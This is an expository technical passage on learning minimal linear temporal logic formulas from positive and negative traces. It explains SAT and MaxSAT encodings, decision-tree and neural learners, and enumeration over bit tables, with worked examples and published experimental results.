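A SAT solver is a program for the satisfiability problem of propositional logic. It takes a list of clauses, each of which joins variables and negated variables with ∨, and outputs an assignment of truth values that makes every clause true, or "unsatisfiable" if there is none. Most solvers set a variable tentatively and follow the consequences. For example, given the clauses p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ r and ¬p ∨ ¬r, a solver might first make p true. Then ¬p ∨ r forces r to be true, but ¬p ∨ ¬r forces it to be false. The solver records ¬p as a new clause so that it doesn't make p true again, and p ∨ q then forces q to be true. If the list also contained ¬q, the solver would have no tentative choice left to undo, and it would output "unsatisfiable".

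The hardness proofs translated known hard problems into samples of traces. Neider and Gavran instead translate a sample into clauses for an existing SAT solver. For a given size n, the clauses are satisfiable exactly when some formula with n nodes separates the sample, and any satisfying assignment encodes such a formula. The learner tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first size where the clauses are satisfiable.

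### Variables for an unknown formula

Each node stands for one distinct subformula. The nodes have numbers from 1 to n, and each node has a larger number than its children. Node n is therefore the whole formula, and node 1 is a letter. For F(a ∧ X b), we could number a as 1, b as 2, X b as 3, a ∧ X b as 4 and the whole formula as 5.

There are four kinds of variables:

| Variable | True when |
|---|---|
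| x(i, s) | node i carries the symbol s, which is a letter or an operator |
| l(i, j) | node j is the left child, or the only child, of node i |
| r(i, j) | node j is the right child of node i |
| y(i, t) | the subformula at node i is true at position t of the trace |

Each trace has its own copy of the y variables, which form the rows of the bit table we used earlier to check a formula. But now the solver has to fill in the table and find the formula at the same time.

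Some of the clauses ensure that the x, l and r variables describe a formula. They require each node to carry exactly one symbol, node 1 to carry a letter, and every other node to have exactly one left child and one right child. If a node carries a letter or an operator that takes one argument, the learner ignores the children it doesn't need. To require exactly one symbol at node i, we use one clause that joins x(i, s) for all symbols s with ∨, and a clause ¬x(i, s) ∨ ¬x(i, s′) for every two different symbols s and s′.

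### Clauses for letters and operators

Neider and Gavran write their encoding for infinite repeating traces and say it is easy to adapt to finite ones. The clauses below are for a finite trace with ℓ positions.

If node i is labeled with the letter a, then y(i, t) must be true at exactly the positions t where the trace has an a. We add the clause ¬x(i, a) ∨ y(i, t) for each of these positions and ¬x(i, a) ∨ ¬y(i, t) for every other position.

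If node i carries X and its child is node j, then y(i, t) must equal y(j, t+1). This takes two clauses for each position before the last:

- ¬x(i, X) ∨ ¬l(i, j) ∨ ¬y(i, t) ∨ y(j, t+1)
- ¬x(i, X) ∨ ¬l(i, j) ∨ y(i, t) ∨ ¬y(j, t+1).

If node i isn't labeled X, or node j isn't its child, both clauses are automatically true. X φ is always false at the last position, ℓ, so we add the clause ¬x(i, X) ∨ ¬y(i, ℓ).

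For ∧, with left child j and right child k, every clause begins with ¬x(i, ∧) ∨ ¬l(i, j) ∨ ¬r(i, k) and continues with one of these endings:

- ¬y(i, t) ∨ y(j, t)
- ¬y(i, t) ∨ y(k, t)
- y(i, t) ∨ ¬y(j, t) ∨ ¬y(k, t).

For U we use the rule from the earlier bit table, which needs only the current position and the next one. After the same beginning, with U in place of ∧, the endings are:

- y(i, t) ∨ ¬y(k, t)
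- y(i, t) ∨ ¬y(j, t) ∨ ¬y(i, t+1)
- ¬y(i, t) ∨ y(k, t) ∨ y(j, t)
- ¬y(i, t) ∨ y(k, t) ∨ y(i, t+1).

At the last position, y(i, ℓ) must simply equal y(k, ℓ). The other operators work in the same way.

Finally, one clause per trace encodes its label by requiring y(n, 1) to be true if the trace is positive and false if it is negative.

### A worked example

In the earlier sample, P = {ab} and N = {aab}. At size 1, the only node carries a or b. If it carries a, its row for aab has a 1 at the first position, which must be 0 because aab is a negative example. If it carries b, its row for ab has a 0 at the first position, which must be 1 because ab is a positive example. Neither choice satisfies the constraints, so the solver outputs "unsatisfiable".

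At size 2, node 1 carries a letter and node 2 can carry an operator with node 1 as its child. Suppose the solver tries X at node 2. The label of ab requires X φ to be true at position 1, so φ must be true at position 2 of ab. That position has a b, so node 1 must carry b. The remaining bits follow:

| Node | ab: 1 | ab: 2 | aab: 1 | aab: 2 | aab: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
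| 2: X b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Node 2 has a 1 at the first position of ab and a 0 at the first position of aab, as the labels require, so the learner outputs X b.

To check whether another formula of this size exists, we add a clause that forbids the one the solver found, here ¬x(1, b) ∨ ¬x(2, X). The solver now outputs "unsatisfiable", so X b is the only smallest formula. For P = {ab} and N = {aa}, the same procedure would find both X b and F b before the solver outputs "unsatisfiable".

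### Why the result is minimal

By the time the learner outputs a formula, the solver's "unsatisfiable" answers have established that no smaller formula separates the sample. Without those answers, we would know that the formula separates the sample but not that it is the smallest.

The last of these answers is enough on its own, because the clauses don't require the formula to use every node. If a formula of size 2 separates a sample, the clauses are also satisfiable at size 3, 4 and so on. So if they are unsatisfiable at size n − 1, they are unsatisfiable at every smaller size.

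We can check that a formula separates the sample by filling in one table of bits per trace. Checking that no smaller formula does is harder, because it requires a proof that the clauses have no satisfying assignment. Many solvers can write out such a proof for a separate program to check, but it may be exponentially long, and no known kind of proof is always short.

If we allow only some of the operators, there may be no separating formula. The learner then needs a size bound, or a separate test for whether such a formula exists, to avoid searching forever.

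If we stop the learner early, we get a lower bound on the size of the smallest formula but no separating formula. For example, if time runs out while the solver is still working on size 12, after ruling out all smaller sizes, we know only that the smallest formula has size at least 12.

### How large the SAT problem becomes

Let L be the total length of all the traces and K the number of letters. With the eight operators that Neider and Gavran use (¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U), the number of variables is

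n(K + 8) + n(n − 1) + nL.

The first two terms count the variables that describe the formula, and nL counts the bits in the tables. For the worked example at size 2, the sum is 20 + 2 + 10 = 32 variables. For size 10, three letters and 100 traces of 1,000 positions each, it is 110 + 90 + 1,000,000. On long traces nL dominates, but once the solver has fixed the 200 variables that describe the formula, the clauses determine all million bits.

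There are many more clauses than variables because each node's children aren't fixed in advance. We need a separate copy of the clauses for ∧ for every node i and every pair of possible children. At size 10 there are 285 such combinations, so ∧ alone takes 3 × 285 = 855 clauses per position. All eight operators and the letters together take about 418 million clauses, while describing a well-formed formula takes only 819. At four bytes for each variable in a clause, the clauses would fill about 9 gigabytes before the solver starts.

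On long traces, the number of clauses generally grows like n³L, so it doubles when the traces are twice as long and increases about eightfold when the formula is twice as large.

Neider and Gavran's bound is much larger for long traces. They give O(n² + nL) variables, which matches the count above, but a total size of O(n² + n³ Σ ℓ³), where Σ ℓ³ is the sum of the cubed trace lengths. The cube comes from "until" (U). On an infinite repeating trace, the position after the last stored one is the first position of the repeating block, so the rule for U can be circular. For a U b on the trace aaa..., the rule only requires that y, the variable for a U b, be true if and only if y is true, so the solver could set y to true even though b never occurs.

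To prevent this, Neider and Gavran list every position where the right-hand side might become true and, for each one, every earlier position where the left-hand side must hold. Each choice of node and children takes a few hundred entries for a trace with ten stored positions, the length used in their synthetic tests. The same list for a finite trace of 1,000 positions would have about 167 million entries. The shorter rule for U is safe on finite traces because the last position has no successor.

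All of these sizes are polynomial, but the solver may still need exponential time. The size of the formula affects running time most, as it did for exhaustive search. In *Towards ILP-based LTLf passive learning*, Ielo, Law and colleagues (2026) found that running times in their tests rose exponentially with the size of the target formula and depended less on the number of traces or their total length.

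### Decision trees over small formulas

Neider and Gavran's second algorithm handles larger samples by giving the SAT solver only a few traces at a time. It draws a subset of the sample, by default three positive and three negative traces, and uses the solver to find a smallest formula for this subset. It then makes traces that no formula has yet classified correctly more likely to be drawn next. It repeats this until, for every pair of a positive and a negative trace, at least one of the formulas is true on the positive trace and false on the negative one.

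The algorithm then evaluates every formula on every trace and gives the results to a standard decision-tree learner. Any two traces with different labels differ on at least one of the formulas, so some tree classifies the whole sample correctly.

Such a tree might first test F a. If F a is false it accepts, and if F a is true it accepts only if X b is true as well. Written as a formula, this is

(F a ∧ X b) ∨ ¬F a,

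which has seven distinct subformulas. The equivalent formula F a → X b has only five, so the algorithm doesn't guarantee a smallest formula.

Neider and Gavran compared the two algorithms on 192 samples generated from common specification patterns. The formulas from the decision trees were on average 1.41 times as large as those from the first algorithm. About 70% were the same size, but some were four times as large.

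A smallest formula for a small subset of the sample is also a smallest formula for the whole sample if it separates the whole sample, because any formula that separates the whole sample also separates the subset and so can't be smaller. This is the case whenever the tree consists of a single test. With the default setting, the trees had an average of about three tests, and the solver never ran out of time. With subsets of ten positive and ten negative traces, the average fell to 1.2 tests, but the solver ran out of time on 8 of the 192 samples.

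### Encoding through alternating automata

*Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) works with finite traces from the start. Its clauses describe an alternating automaton, a machine that reads a trace one position at a time and may split into several copies that must all accept. Each state corresponds to a subformula, so we can read the formula directly off the automaton the solver finds.

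The variables record where each subformula *has to be* true, rather than whether it is true at each position. To check a U b on aab, we start with the obligation that a U b is true at position 1. There is no b there, so we need a at position 1 and a U b at position 2. Position 2 has no b either, so we need a there and a U b at position 3. The b at position 3 meets this last obligation.

This takes fewer clauses because each rule only has to work in one direction. If φ ∧ ψ has to be true at some position, then so do φ and ψ, but nothing has to follow when both happen to be true. For U, two of the four endings listed above are enough.

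On negative traces, the variables record where a subformula has to be *false*, and the rules for the operators swap roles. A conjunction is false if either part is false, while a disjunction is false only if both are. Camacho and McIlraith can therefore use the same automaton for positive and negative traces.

Camacho and McIlraith's learner also tries sizes in increasing order, and they prove that it returns a smallest formula. Negation may appear only directly before a letter, and ¬a counts as one node rather than two. Optional clauses forbid shared subformulas, which makes the learner count tree nodes. Camacho and McIlraith left these clauses out in their tests. Neider and Roy consider the resulting encoding almost identical to that of Neider and Gavran.

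One of their experiments shows that a smallest formula may not fully describe the behaviour it identifies. A planning program produced traces for four behaviours, each of which shipped five orders in its own fixed sequence. The learner had to separate one behaviour from the other three. It found a formula that means "order 5 is not shipped until four stacks are available", which classified every test trace correctly. But the formula doesn't give the shipping sequence. It is true of the target behaviour and false of the others only because of the rules that all four had to follow.

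### Fixing the shape of the formula

Most of the 285 combinations at size 10 come from not knowing which nodes are connected. *Exact Synthesis of LTL Properties from Traces* (Riener, 2019) removes this uncertainty by choosing the shape of the formula before calling the solver. For example, the formulas F X a and G G b have the same shape, while a ∧ b has a different one. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Ghiorzi, Colledanchise and colleagues, 2023) describes Riener's method as listing all the possible graphs and solving a separate SAT problem for each.

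A formula of size 10 has at most nine nodes with operators, so if we know the children of every node, we need at most 27 clauses for ∧ per position instead of 855. However, we then have to solve a separate, smaller problem for each shape, and the number of shapes grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

The small problems are independent, so different processors can solve them in parallel. Once one processor finds a separating formula, the others can stop. The formula is still guaranteed to be minimal as long as the learner rules out every shape of a smaller size before returning it, since the shapes of a given size together cover all formulas of that size. Riener's abstract reports a 20-fold speedup over the previous state of the art.

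### Answer set programming and SMT

In answer set programming (ASP), we describe a problem with rules that derive facts from other facts, and a solver searches for a set of facts that satisfies all of them. Ielo and colleagues use facts for the nodes, edges and symbols of an unknown syntax tree, much like the x, l and r variables. "Until" needs only two rules:

- φ U ψ holds at a position if ψ holds there.
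- φ U ψ holds at a position if φ holds there and φ U ψ holds at the next position.

An ASP solver treats anything it can't derive as false, so it needs no further rules for when φ U ψ fails.

Ielo and colleagues' encoding also avoids some duplicated work. Neider and Gavran's numbering allows several descriptions of the same formula, and the solver may have to rule out every one of them to prove that no formula of a given size fits the traces. For example, F a ∧ X b has six descriptions, because we can number a and F a before, after or in between b and X b. Ielo and colleagues instead number the nodes level by level from the top, which leaves a single numbering for each tree.

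In one version of their learner, the tree grows one node at a time, and the solver keeps its rules for the smaller trees. The first formula it finds is again a smallest one, this time measured in tree nodes.

Another version uses ILASP, a system that learns logic programs from examples. ILASP looks for the shortest list of facts that describes a suitable tree. A tree with n nodes has n symbols and n − 1 edges, so its description has 2n − 1 facts, and the shortest description belongs to the smallest tree. ILASP begins with a few traces and adds another when its current formula misclassifies one. Like Neider and Gavran's decision trees, it works with small subsets, but it continues until a single smallest formula for the subset separates the whole sample. By the earlier argument, this formula is minimal. However, the user has to set a maximum size in advance, which was 10 in the experiments,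 and ILASP finds nothing if every separating formula is larger.

Ielo and colleagues compare their learner with SySLite, the tool described in *SYSLITE Syntax Guided Synthesis of PLTL Formulas from Finite Traces*. SySLite learns formulas whose operators refer to earlier positions. One of its algorithms uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which can work directly with objects such as numbers or rows of bits. The solver can treat a subformula's whole row as one object and compute "and" as a single bitwise operation. Neider and Roy list this approach among those that guarantee a smallest formula.

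*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) uses an SMT encoding for traces that are themselves uncertain. Each demonstration has several estimates of what happened, and the solver chooses among them while it looks for a formula up to a given maximum size. Some of the constraints are optional, a technique that can also be used to learn from mislabelled traces.

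### Restricting the form of the formula

If the user knows something about the formula's form, a few extra clauses can exclude formulas that don't fit. For instance, the clause x(n, G) limits the search to formulas that begin with G. The learner then finds a smallest separating formula of this form, but there may be a smaller one of another form. With P = {aa} and N = {ba}, it would return G a, although the letter a alone separates the two sets.

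*Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) presents ATLAS, a tool that lets users write such restrictions in a richer logical language. ATLAS translates the restrictions and the sample into a single optimisation problem for a solver. This makes the method flexible, but the encoding must still allow for every LTL operator, even if the restrictions exclude most of them.

*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) gives this as the reason ATLAS is too slow in practice for GR(1) formulas, an important class. A GR(1) formula has the fixed form "if the environment meets certain assumptions, then the system meets certain guarantees." The temporal operators are always in the same places, so the learner GR1MINE builds them into its clauses, and the solver only has to find the propositional parts.

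## Mislabelled traces and MaxSAT

The learners in the previous section fit every label in the sample, including wrong ones. Suppose a robot starts each run in one of four rooms or at its charging dock, and a user accepts a run if the robot makes a delivery. Let rᵢ mean that the robot is in room i, let d mean that it delivers, and write ∅ for a position where none of these hold. The user labels ten runs, one of them incorrectly.

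| Traces | Label | F d |
|---|---|---|
| {r₁}; {d}, {r₂}; {d}, {r₃}; {d}, {r₄}; {d} | positive | true |
| {d}; ∅ | positive | true |
| {r₁}; ∅, {r₂}; ∅, {r₃}; ∅, {r₄}; ∅ | negative | false |
| ∅; {d} | negative (a mistake) | true |

The intended formula F d has size 2 and agrees with nine of the ten labels. A formula that agrees with all ten must contain r₁, because {r₁}; {d} and ∅; {d} have different labels and differ only in r₁. The same holds for the other three rooms. It must also contain d, to tell {r₁}; {d} from {r₁}; ∅. A formula with five different propositions has size at least 9, and

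(r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃ ∨ r₄) U d

has exactly this size and separates the sample. So one wrong label raises the minimal size from 2 to 9. With 100 rooms, the same construction has 202 traces and a smallest separating formula of size 201, although F d is still wrong about only one of them. The formula now grows as fast as the sample, so the earlier guarantee of accurate prediction no longer applies.

A wrong label can also make separation impossible. If the robot makes the same run twice and the user accepts it once and rejects it once, no formula agrees with both labels. In a logic without negation, even two different traces can be impossible to separate, as we saw earlier with ab labelled positive and abb negative.

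### Hard and soft clauses

Maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT, is a version of SAT in which some clauses are optional. The variant relevant to noisy samples has *hard* clauses, which an assignment must satisfy, and *soft* clauses, which are optional and have weights. The solver looks for an assignment that satisfies every hard clause and maximizes the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses. For example, with the hard clause ¬p ∨ ¬q and the soft clauses p (weight 3) and q (weight 2), the best assignment makes p true and q false, for a total weight of 3.

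*MaxSAT-based temporal logic inference from noisy data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2022) applies this to the SAT encoding of Neider and Gavran. The clauses that describe a well-formed formula and compute its truth value at every position of every trace stay hard. Only the last clause for each trace, which requires the formula to agree with the label, becomes soft. For a sample of m traces, each soft clause has weight 1/m, so the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses is the share of traces that the formula classifies correctly.

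The user chooses a threshold κ, the largest share of traces that the formula may misclassify. The learner then tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first size where the solver reaches a soft weight of at least 1 − κ. For the robot sample with κ = 0.1, this goes as follows:

- At size 1, the best formula is d, which means that the robot delivers at the first position. It misses four positive traces, so the satisfied weight is 0.6 and the learner goes on.
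- At size 2, F d violates only the clause for the mislabelled trace. The satisfied weight is 0.9, and the learner outputs F d.

X d would have been wrong about two traces, because it is also false on {d}; ∅.

In the SAT version, an "unsatisfiable" answer rules out a size. In the MaxSAT version, the hard clauses can always be satisfied, because some formula of size n always exists. In the example, the solver's guarantee that no assignment exceeds 0.6 rules out size 1. Gaglione and colleagues prove that the output is a smallest formula among those that misclassify at most a share κ of the traces. No formula of the same size makes fewer errors, though a larger one may.

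If the intended formula disagrees with at most a share κ of the labels, it is a candidate, so the output is guaranteed to be no larger, though it may be a different formula. If the user in the example always rejected deliveries that start at the dock, more data would only reinforce the mistake, and the share of labels that F d disagrees with would eventually exceed any small threshold.

### Size against error

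The robot sample allows three answers, depending on the threshold:

| Threshold κ | Smallest formula | Size | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | (r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃ ∨ r₄) U d | 9 | 0 |
| from 0.1 to below 0.4 | F d | 2 | 1 |
| from 0.4 to below 0.5 | d | 1 | 4 |

We can't determine from the sample which row is right. The user may have made a mistake about the dock, or deliveries from the dock may really be unacceptable. The learner needs the threshold in advance because otherwise it would continue until it reached zero errors. One could instead use the solver to find the best formula of each size and compare them, but someone must still decide how many errors an extra node must remove to justify adding it.

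If the threshold is too low, the learner spends its time explaining wrong labels, and if it is too high, the learner can ignore part of the real pattern. The second problem arises easily when one class is rare. In an example from Gaglione and colleagues, the sample has one positive and 99 negative traces, so the formula "false" misclassifies only 1% of it. Their decision trees avoid this by giving each class half of the total weight, which raises the error of "false" to 50%.

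Allowing one more node in a formula can make the search much longer. Gaglione and colleagues also learned formulas of signal temporal logic, an extension of LTL to real-valued measurements, from 300 runs of a simulated robot that pushes a ball. For one of the robot's strategies, a formula of size 2 misclassified 19.33% of the runs and took 37 seconds to find. A formula of size 3 misclassified 15.67%, or 11 fewer runs, but took 38 minutes to find, about 60 times as long.

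Allowing errors also increases the number of traces we need. When the learner's formula fits every trace, the earlier bound for size 10 was 377 traces. When it may misclassify some, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

for the error on the sample to be within ε of the error on new traces, for every formula in the class H at once. With the same class and the same values of ε and δ as before, this is about 1,920 traces.

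### Why the problem stays hard

With κ = 0, the learner must find a smallest formula that agrees with every label, which is the original NP-hard problem. The same is true for any κ below 1/m, because a single error exceeds the threshold. An algorithm that handled every threshold quickly would therefore solve the original problem quickly.

A fixed threshold such as 5% doesn't make the problem easier, at least if a sample may contain the same trace with both labels. Given a hard sample of 90 traces, we can add five traces that each occur once as positive and once as negative. The new sample has 100 labelled traces, so a threshold of 5% allows five errors. Every formula makes exactly five errors on the added traces, so a formula that meets the threshold must classify the original 90 correctly. The same padding works for samples of any size and any fixed threshold below one half.

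Gaglione and colleagues exclude samples that contradict themselves in this way, but the argument doesn't need such samples for LTL(X, ∧). A formula of size k in this logic depends only on the first k positions of a trace, so two longer traces that first differ after position k can replace the two copies of the same trace. For full LTL, the problem becomes easy at a threshold of one half, because either "true" or "false" correctly classifies at least half of any sample.

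### Tests with wrong labels

For their main experiment, Gaglione and colleagues generated 148 samples from 12 common specification patterns, such as G(p₁ → G ¬p₀), which means "after p₁, p₀ never happens". The samples contained between 12 and 1,000 traces of up to 15 positions. They then made a noisy copy of each sample by flipping the labels of up to 5% of its traces, chosen at random. Each run had a 900-second limit.

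| Learner | Timeouts, clean | Average time | Average size | Timeouts, noisy | Average time | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 36 | 293 s | 3.76 | 124 | 781 s | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.001 | 47 | 357 s | 3.47 | 130 | 801 s | 4.89 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 218 s | 2.86 | 87 | 549 s | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 212 s | 2.59 | 40 | 276 s | 2.54 |
| SAT trees, κ = 0.05 | 51 | 342 s | 5.92 | 127 | 786 s | 9.62 |
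| MaxSAT trees, κ = 0.05, μ = 0.8 | 23 | 175 s | 6.77 | 85 | 544 s | 7.05 |
| MaxSAT trees, κ = 0.05, μ = 0.6 | 7 | 75 s | 30.91 | 38 | 282 s | 56.55 |

Wrong labels slow the SAT learner greatly. It ran out of time on 24% of the clean samples and 84% of the noisy ones. MaxSAT with κ = 0.001 allows almost no errors, and it did slightly worse than SAT because optimisation is harder for a solver than plain satisfiability. MaxSAT gains its advantage by stopping at smaller formulas. On samples where both learners returned formulas of the same size, Gaglione and colleagues found that MaxSAT was no faster.

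With κ = 0.05, the original pattern always met the threshold because at most 5% of the labels were wrong, but the learner still timed out on 87 of the 148 noisy samples. Doubling the threshold to 0.10 cut this to 40, but it also gave smaller formulas on the clean samples. A formula smaller than every separating formula of a clean sample must misclassify some correctly labelled traces, so part of the speed came from dropping part of the pattern. Gaglione and colleagues compared times and sizes but not how often each learner recovered the original pattern, so we cannot tell from their results how often this mattered. The average sizes also leave out timed-out runs, so different rows average over different samples.

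The last three rows of the table are for decision trees. Neider and Gavran's SAT trees combine formulas that each fit a few traces perfectly. Gaglione and colleagues build the MaxSAT trees by finding the smallest formula that splits the whole sample with a score of at least μ, then splitting each part in the same way. The score is the share of traces classified correctly, with equal total weight for both classes. A branch ends when at most a share κ of its traces belong to the minority class, so the finished tree misclassifies at most a share κ of the whole sample. The tree need not correspond to a smallest formula.

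A low μ makes each formula easy to find but requires more of them. With μ = 0.6, the trees were by far the fastest on clean samples, but the formulas they represent averaged 31 nodes there and 57 on noisy samples, which is hardly readable as an explanation. With μ = 0.8, the sizes stayed near 7, but the number of timeouts was almost the same as for MaxSAT without trees. On the ball-pushing robot, the trees fit all four strategies perfectly for suitable values of μ, while the search for a single error-free formula timed out.

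Traces can also contain errors in the facts themselves, for example when a sensor records them wrongly. To handle such errors, *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* limits the possible corrections of each trace by Hamming distance, the number of entries in which two traces differ. It then solves the learning problem by pseudo-Boolean optimisation, a relative of MaxSAT. On uncertain traces, its formulas were closer to the true ones than those of a SAT-based learner.

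### Neural learners

Several researchers have replaced the solver with a neural network, which tolerates some wrong labels because it is trained only to fit the data well on average. In *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator*, Walke, Ritter and colleagues (2021) train a network to classify traces, round its internal values to 0 or 1, and turn the resulting truth table into a formula. They report that it scales to larger formulas than earlier methods and stays accurate under noise. In his honours thesis, Walke compared this network with a MaxSAT version of Camacho and McIlraith's encoding, and found that both could learn formulas from noisy data where the SAT method timed out.

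Luo, Liang and colleagues, in *Bridging LTLf Inference to GNN Inference for Learning LTLf Formulae*, use a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points. Each position of the trace is a point connected to the next position, and has one number for each subformula. The right weights make these numbers equal to the bits in the table we used earlier to check a formula. For φ ∧ ψ, the network adds the two values and subtracts 1. The result is 1 if both are true and 0 or less otherwise, and the network replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. For φ U ψ, it computes

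2·ψ + φ + (the value of φ U ψ at the next position) − 1.

This value is at least 1 if ψ is true, or if φ is true and φ U ψ is true at the next position. Otherwise, it is at most 0. Luo and colleagues prove that such weights exist for every LTLf formula.

Training starts from arbitrary real weights, rather than searching among these exact ones, and gradually adjusts them to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and the label, plus a penalty that favours weights near zero. This objective includes neither the size of a formula nor its number of errors. Afterwards, a second procedure compares the learned weights with the ideal ones for each operator, keeps the best 100 candidates, and picks the formula that classifies the training traces most accurately, choosing the smaller one in a tie.

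In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a row of learned weights contains 1, 1.8 and 1 with a constant of −1. This is close to the pattern 1, 2, 1, −1 for "until", so the procedure interprets the row as an "until" formula. But the row also has a weight of 0.7 for another subformula, which the procedure drops because it isn't part of that pattern. The formula can therefore behave differently from the network, and Luo and colleagues found that the two differed significantly in accuracy.

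They tested the learner on random formulas over five propositions, with 50 formulas for each number of operators. The training sample for each formula had 500 traces of up to 20 positions, and they measured accuracy on 1,000 new traces, half of them positive. Each learner had an hour per formula. The table shows the results without noise.

| Operators in the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
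| Luo and colleagues: accuracy (all 50 solved) | 93.5% | 86.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 78.5% |
| Camacho and McIlraith: solved | 50 | 47 | 35 | 20 | 8 |
| Camacho and McIlraith: accuracy when solved | 99.8% | 97.9% | 97.1% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| MaxSAT trees: solved | 49 | 19 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| MaxSAT trees: accuracy when solved | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The neural learner always returns a formula, but at nine or more operators that formula misclassifies more than a fifth of new traces. If we replace each timeout with coin flips, the SAT learner is still more accurate at nine operators, with 83% against the neural learner's 78%. At twelve, its accuracy is 68%, lower than the neural learner's.

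Luo and colleagues then flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels. The SAT learner and the MaxSAT trees solved none of the noisy samples. The neural learner was more accurate than BayesLTL, a Bayesian method restricted to templates. Their settings do not include a threshold for the MaxSAT trees, and a threshold below the noise rate would force the trees to fit flipped labels.

At 40% label noise, even a perfect optimiser would have trouble finding the true formula. Suppose a rival formula disagrees with the true one on 50 of the 500 traces. On those 50, the true formula matches about 30 labels and the rival about 20, but about one time in twenty the rival matches more by chance. With millions of rivals, some will fit the sample better than the true formula.

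In *End-to-End Learning of LTLf Formulae by Faithful LTLf Encoding*, Wan, Liang and colleagues (2024) address the gap between network and formula by constraining the weights during training so that the network's computation follows the meaning of the operators. They report up to 7% better accuracy. According to Neider and Roy, one can then always reliably read a formula off the trained network, but their survey lists no guarantees for this learner or the one by Luo and colleagues.

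We can still count the errors of any learned formula by evaluating it on the sample. But if a neural learner returns a formula that misclassifies 20% of the traces, we can't tell whether 20% of the labels are wrong, whether the target needs a larger formula, or whether training missed a better formula of the same size. If a MaxSAT solver finishes, it rules out the last possibility by proving that no formula of that size has fewer errors.

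## Enumerating formulas, on ordinary processors and on GPUs

A learner can also build formulas in order of size and test each one, without using a solver or a network. A naive search takes thousands of years at size 20. Practical versions are much faster because they test each formula with a few processor instructions and discard most of them early.

Bottom-up enumeration starts with the letters, which are the formulas of size 1. To get the formulas of size k + 1, the learner puts X, F, G or ¬ in front of every formula of size k, and uses ∧, ∨ or U to join every pair of formulas whose sizes add up to k. It stores what it builds, so it never re-evaluates the parts of a larger formula. Because the learner finishes each size before it starts the next, the first separating formula it finds is a smallest one. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) traces the technique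 to Transit and Escher, two tools from 2013 that generate programs.

### Computing a table from the tables of the parts

For each formula, the learner stores a characteristic table, which holds the formula's row of bits for every trace. On the trace aabaa, the letter a has the row 11011. Shifting this row to the left gives 10110, the row for X a. A processor can shift a row of 64 bits in one instruction and combine two such rows with "and" or "or" in another.

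F φ is true at a position if φ is true there, or one place later, or two places later, and so on. We could shift the row for φ once for each of these cases and join the results with "or", but it is faster to double the length of the shift each time. Suppose φ is true only at the last of eight positions:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| φ | 00000001 |
| shift by 1, then "or" with the previous row | 00000011 |
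| shift by 2, then "or" | 00001111 |
| shift by 4, then "or" | 11111111 |

Three steps give the same result as seven single shifts, and a trace of 64 positions needs six steps. The learner computes G φ as ¬F¬φ. For G a on the trace aabaa, it flips the bits of 11011 to get 00100, applies F to get 11100, and flips the bits again to get 00011. This is correct because the trace contains only a's from position 4 on.

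For φ U ψ, a 1 in the row for ψ may spread to the left only across positions where φ is true. The learner therefore updates a second row, which marks where φ stays true for the next one, two or four positions. For a U b on aabaa, the two rows develop as follows:

| Step | a U b | Where a stays true |
|---|---|---|
| start | 00100 | 11011 (for one position) |
| shift by 1 | 01100 | 10010 (for two positions) |
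| shift by 2 | 11100 | 00000 (for four positions) |

In each step, the learner shifts a copy of the first row, keeps only the 1s at positions where the second row also has a 1, and adds them to the first row. It then shifts a copy of the second row by the same distance and replaces the second row with the bitwise "and" of the two. After the first step, the second row is 10010, because two a's in a row begin at positions 1 and 4. The next step can then carry the 1 for the b at position 3 to position 1.

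These rules come from Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024), in *LTL learning on GPUs*. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the trace length, while they say earlier implementations take quadratic time or worse. Part of this gap is due to how the earlier tools were written, since a single pass from right to left takes only linear time. The running time is logarithmic only if a shift takes the same time however long the row is. A row of 1,000 bits fills 16 machine words, so each of its ten steps takes at least 16 shifts.

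### Keeping one formula per table

Many formulas have the same table. Over the letters a and b and the operators X, F, G, ∧ and ∨, there are 26 formulas of size 3. On the single trace aabaa, only five of them give the learner a new table: XX a, XX b, XF a, XF b and XG a. The rest repeat earlier tables. FG a, for example, has the row 11111, the same as F a.

Two formulas with the same table are observationally equivalent on the sample. According to *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* (2023), the idea goes back to Hennessy and Milner, who proposed it in 1980 to define the meaning of concurrent programs. To save work, an enumerator keeps the first formula it finds for each table and discards the rest. It never builds larger formulas from the discarded ones, so on aabaa it builds 63 formulas of size 4 instead of 126.

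Discarding formulas with duplicate tables doesn't stop the learner from finding a formula of minimal size. Suppose a smallest separating formula contains a subformula χ that the learner discarded. The learner must already have stored another formula χ′ with the same table, and since it works in order of size, χ′ is no larger than χ. As in Bordais and Neider's bound on formula size, we can replace χ with χ′ and the whole formula still separates the sample. We can repeat this, starting with the innermost subformulas, until every subformula is one the learner has stored. *EcoSearch* (2024) gives the same argument for program synthesis in general.

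The argument has some limits:

- It needs size to mean the number of tree nodes. If shared subformulas count once, χ may share parts with the rest of the formula while χ′ does not, so the replacement can make the whole formula larger.
- If the user restricts the form of the formula, the learner may only merge formulas that are allowed in the same places.
- The learner keeps one smallest formula but may discard others that have the same table and a different meaning on new traces.

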